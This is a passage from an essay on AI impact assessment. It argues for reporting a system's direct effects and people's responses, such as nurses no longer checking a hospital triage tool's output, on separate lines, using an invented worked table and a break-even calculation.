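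*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) instead divides effects by order. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, second-order effects are longer-term consequences of its use, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. This division also differs from the one between direct effects and society's responses, because a direct effect, such as the harm from a missed tumor, can take years to appear.

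Their more useful proposal for measuring responses is *field testing*. Hundreds or thousands of people use a system in several sessions over days or weeks, with some features assigned at random, while researchers record what participants do. Researchers could see whether nurses check less in the tenth session than in the first. But a few weeks is too short to show what a trainee fails to learn, and a test with volunteers can't show whether a hospital will cut a night shift.

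For slower and wider effects, Schwartz and colleagues point to program evaluation, the field that produced the studies of job counseling and cash transfers. Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, had already suggested applying the field's methods to AI before and after release. They imagine a company whose AI assistant suggests games and reading for parents to share with their children. One risk is that the assistant leads parents to spend less time with their children, which the company might not discover even if it checked every suggestion.

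### What should an assessment cover?

One view is that developers should assess only the system. They can run the same tests on every model before release, compare the results, and fix the problems they find. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "upstream" safety, because it looks for dangers that don't depend on a particular use, such as a model giving instructions for making bombs. Traditional safety engineers work "downstream". They assess a self-driving car, for example, under the road, speed and weather conditions it will drive in.

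System-only assessment also uses the measures most likely to stay the same when people adapt, such as a tool's error rate on past cases. But a hospital that relied on this rate alone would report 30 fewer errors from its triage tool even though its patients experienced more errors.

In their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety usually can't be judged from a model alone. Their example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link. Such an email can look like an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The danger is in the linked web page, which the model doesn't have access to, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

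Some researchers recommend judging a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing tools, given the defenses already in place. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) adds that AI has its impact when organizations turn its capabilities into products and people adopt them, not when the capabilities improve.

This supports assessing the total effect, since that is what people experience. But the 2024 essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they say studying models makes sense. They also accept some exceptions within misuse, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce in any setting. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the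 system or its surroundings, and that a general rule against either is unhelpful.

A total by itself can also lead to the wrong decision, such as removing the triage tool when restoring the nurses' checks would prevent more errors. Totals also go out of date quickly. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that the help openly available models gave people in finding software flaws added little risk. By November 2026, Britain's cybersecurity agency was describing attackers who used cheap open models. The earlier estimate may well have been right then, but both attackers and models have changed since.

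The remaining option is to report the system's effects and people's responses on separate lines, as California does for biofuels. This suits cases where one estimate is much more reliable than the other, or where different people can act on each, and both are true of the triage tool. It works less well when the system and its users keep changing each other. If a video platform retrains its recommendations every day on what people watched the day before, an assessor can't measure the system's effect with viewers' habits held fixed, because the system changes with those habits. In that case, reporting a total and explaining the feedback may mislead readers less than giving two figures that look precise.

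### A report with separate lines

No law or standard prescribes the following layout. It is a synthesis of methods from program evaluation, causal statistics and the assessment rules above.

1. State what the assessment compares the system with, and what share of people will use it.
2. Estimate the system's effects while named people's responses stay fixed.
3. List who may respond and how, including people who never use the system.
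4. Estimate each response, and give the method, the range and the period it covers. If there is no good estimate, write "not estimated" instead of leaving the response out.
5. Show how much the system's effects and the responses overlap.
6. Name who can act on each line.
7. Say in advance what observation would force a revision.

Suppose a hospital fills this in before installing its triage tool. All its nurses will use the tool, and the hospital expects half of them to stop checking within a year. The table gives the expected change in errors per 10,000 patients after that year, compared with the same department without the tool. The figures are invented and extend the earlier example.

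| Line | Change | Range | Basis | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool, with everyone's habits unchanged | −30 | −35 to −25 | Past cases, and a short trial in which nurses had to check | Developer |
| Half the nurses stop checking | +20 | +8 to +32 | Pilot at a similar hospital | Hospital |
| Patients learn which complaints the tool ranks as urgent | +5 | 0 to +10 | Staff's judgment | Developer and hospital |
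| Total if the night shift stays | −5 | −27 to +17 | Sum of the lines above | |
| The hospital cuts a night shift | +15 | +10 to +20 | Records from earlier staff cuts | Hospital management |
| Total if it cuts the shift | +10 | −17 to +37 | Sum | |
| Trainees learn less about triage | Not estimated | | Would appear after more than a year | Hospital |

The ranges for the totals are wide because they cover the case where every estimate is wrong in the same direction. Even so, the reader can see that the tool itself almost certainly helps, and that most of the uncertainty is about how people will respond.

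A second comparison, with other uses of the same money, may change the decision. If the money would pay for another nurse who prevented 12 errors, the hospital would have 7 more errors with the tool than with the nurse, even if it kept the night shift.

The share of nurses with the tool matters because some responses depend on it. If only three nurses tried the tool, patients would be unlikely to learn how it ranks complaints, and management would have no reason to cut a shift.

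The tool and the nurses' checking still catch some of the same errors. If half the nurses stopped checking, there would be 30 more errors without the tool but only 20 more with it, so the hospital should report an overlap of 10. Because of this overlap, the size of each effect depends on which is calculated first, and the developer and the hospital could each choose the order that makes its own effect look better. A standard form can prevent this by requiring everyone to calculate the tool's effect first, with habits as they were before, and then the effect of the responses with the tool in place.

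The same figures show when the hospital should revise its assessment. If a share *s* of nurses stops checking and the night shift stays, the total change in errors is

−30 + 5 + 40*s*

This reaches zero when *s* is 0.625, so the tool does more harm than good once more than 62.5% of nurses have stopped. If the hospital cuts the shift, the 15 extra errors lower that limit to 25%. The hospital could therefore commit to reviewing its assessment as soon as more than half the nurses have stopped, and also before it decides whether to cut the shift.

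The hospital would need some way to measure how well nurses check the tool's recommendations. Counting how often they override the tool isn't enough, because they have less reason to override a better tool. The hospital could instead include practice cases with deliberately wrong recommendations in regular training and count how many the nurses catch. Nurses who know they are practicing may be more careful than usual, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

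Most of this would fit into the six parts of the European assessment. The comparison and the share of users belong with the description of how the hospital will use the tool, and both kinds of harm belong under specific risks. The measurements of checking would show whether the oversight the hospital describes is taking place. The developer could supply the first line to every customer, and each hospital would add its own responses.

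### Speculation, cost and selective credit

Critics can fairly call the response lines speculative because nobody knows what nurses will do a year from now. Putting a guess in a table can also make it look like a measurement. To limit how many remote possibilities they list, assessors can include a response only if they can name who would respond, explain why, and show that the response might change the decision.

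The break-even calculation also reduces the need to forecast. The hospital can work out that 62.5% of nurses would be too many to stop checking without knowing how many will. It still needs to know how much harm each lapse causes, which it can estimate in a short trial. When even that is impossible, writing "not estimated" at least shows readers that something is missing. If hospitals later publish their results alongside their forecasts, those that install a tool later will have far better evidence than the first one had.

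Time and expense are a more serious objection. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that people commonly see research in real settings as slow and expensive compared with benchmarks. A language model can simulate thousands of users in a short time, but a year of observing nurses can't be sped up. Few hospitals could afford their own trial. For a tool that only assigns meeting rooms, a one-page assessment would be enough.

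Hospitals that buy the same tool could split the cost of a field test. If the test costs $500,000, ten hospitals would pay $50,000 each. Schwartz and colleagues propose testing hubs that bring together experts from universities, companies and civil society, and Havrda and Rakova suggest that developers, governments and civil rights groups build testing systems together. Habits differ between hospitals, so each would still have to measure how its own nurses check the tool's output, but that costs much less than a field test.

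Separate lines could also help a developer count only the responses that make its product look good. Suppose some nurses learn from the triage tool's explanations, which prevents 8 errors. The developer might advertise 38 fewer errors, counting the learning as its own achievement and treating the 20 errors from missing checks as the hospital's problem. A consistent figure would be either 30 fewer errors, which leaves out both responses, or 18 fewer, which includes both.

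Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that developers, who profit from the good uses of AI, should bear some of the cost of the harmful ones. They include adaptation in that cost, such as the effort everyone now has to put into checking whether a realistic photograph is genuine.

An assessment form can enforce the same consistency by requiring one list of responders and one time period for both benefits and harms. The developer and the hospital should agree on the list and the period before they see any results. If either later wants to add a helpful response, an outside reviewer should first look for harmful responses by the same people over the same period.
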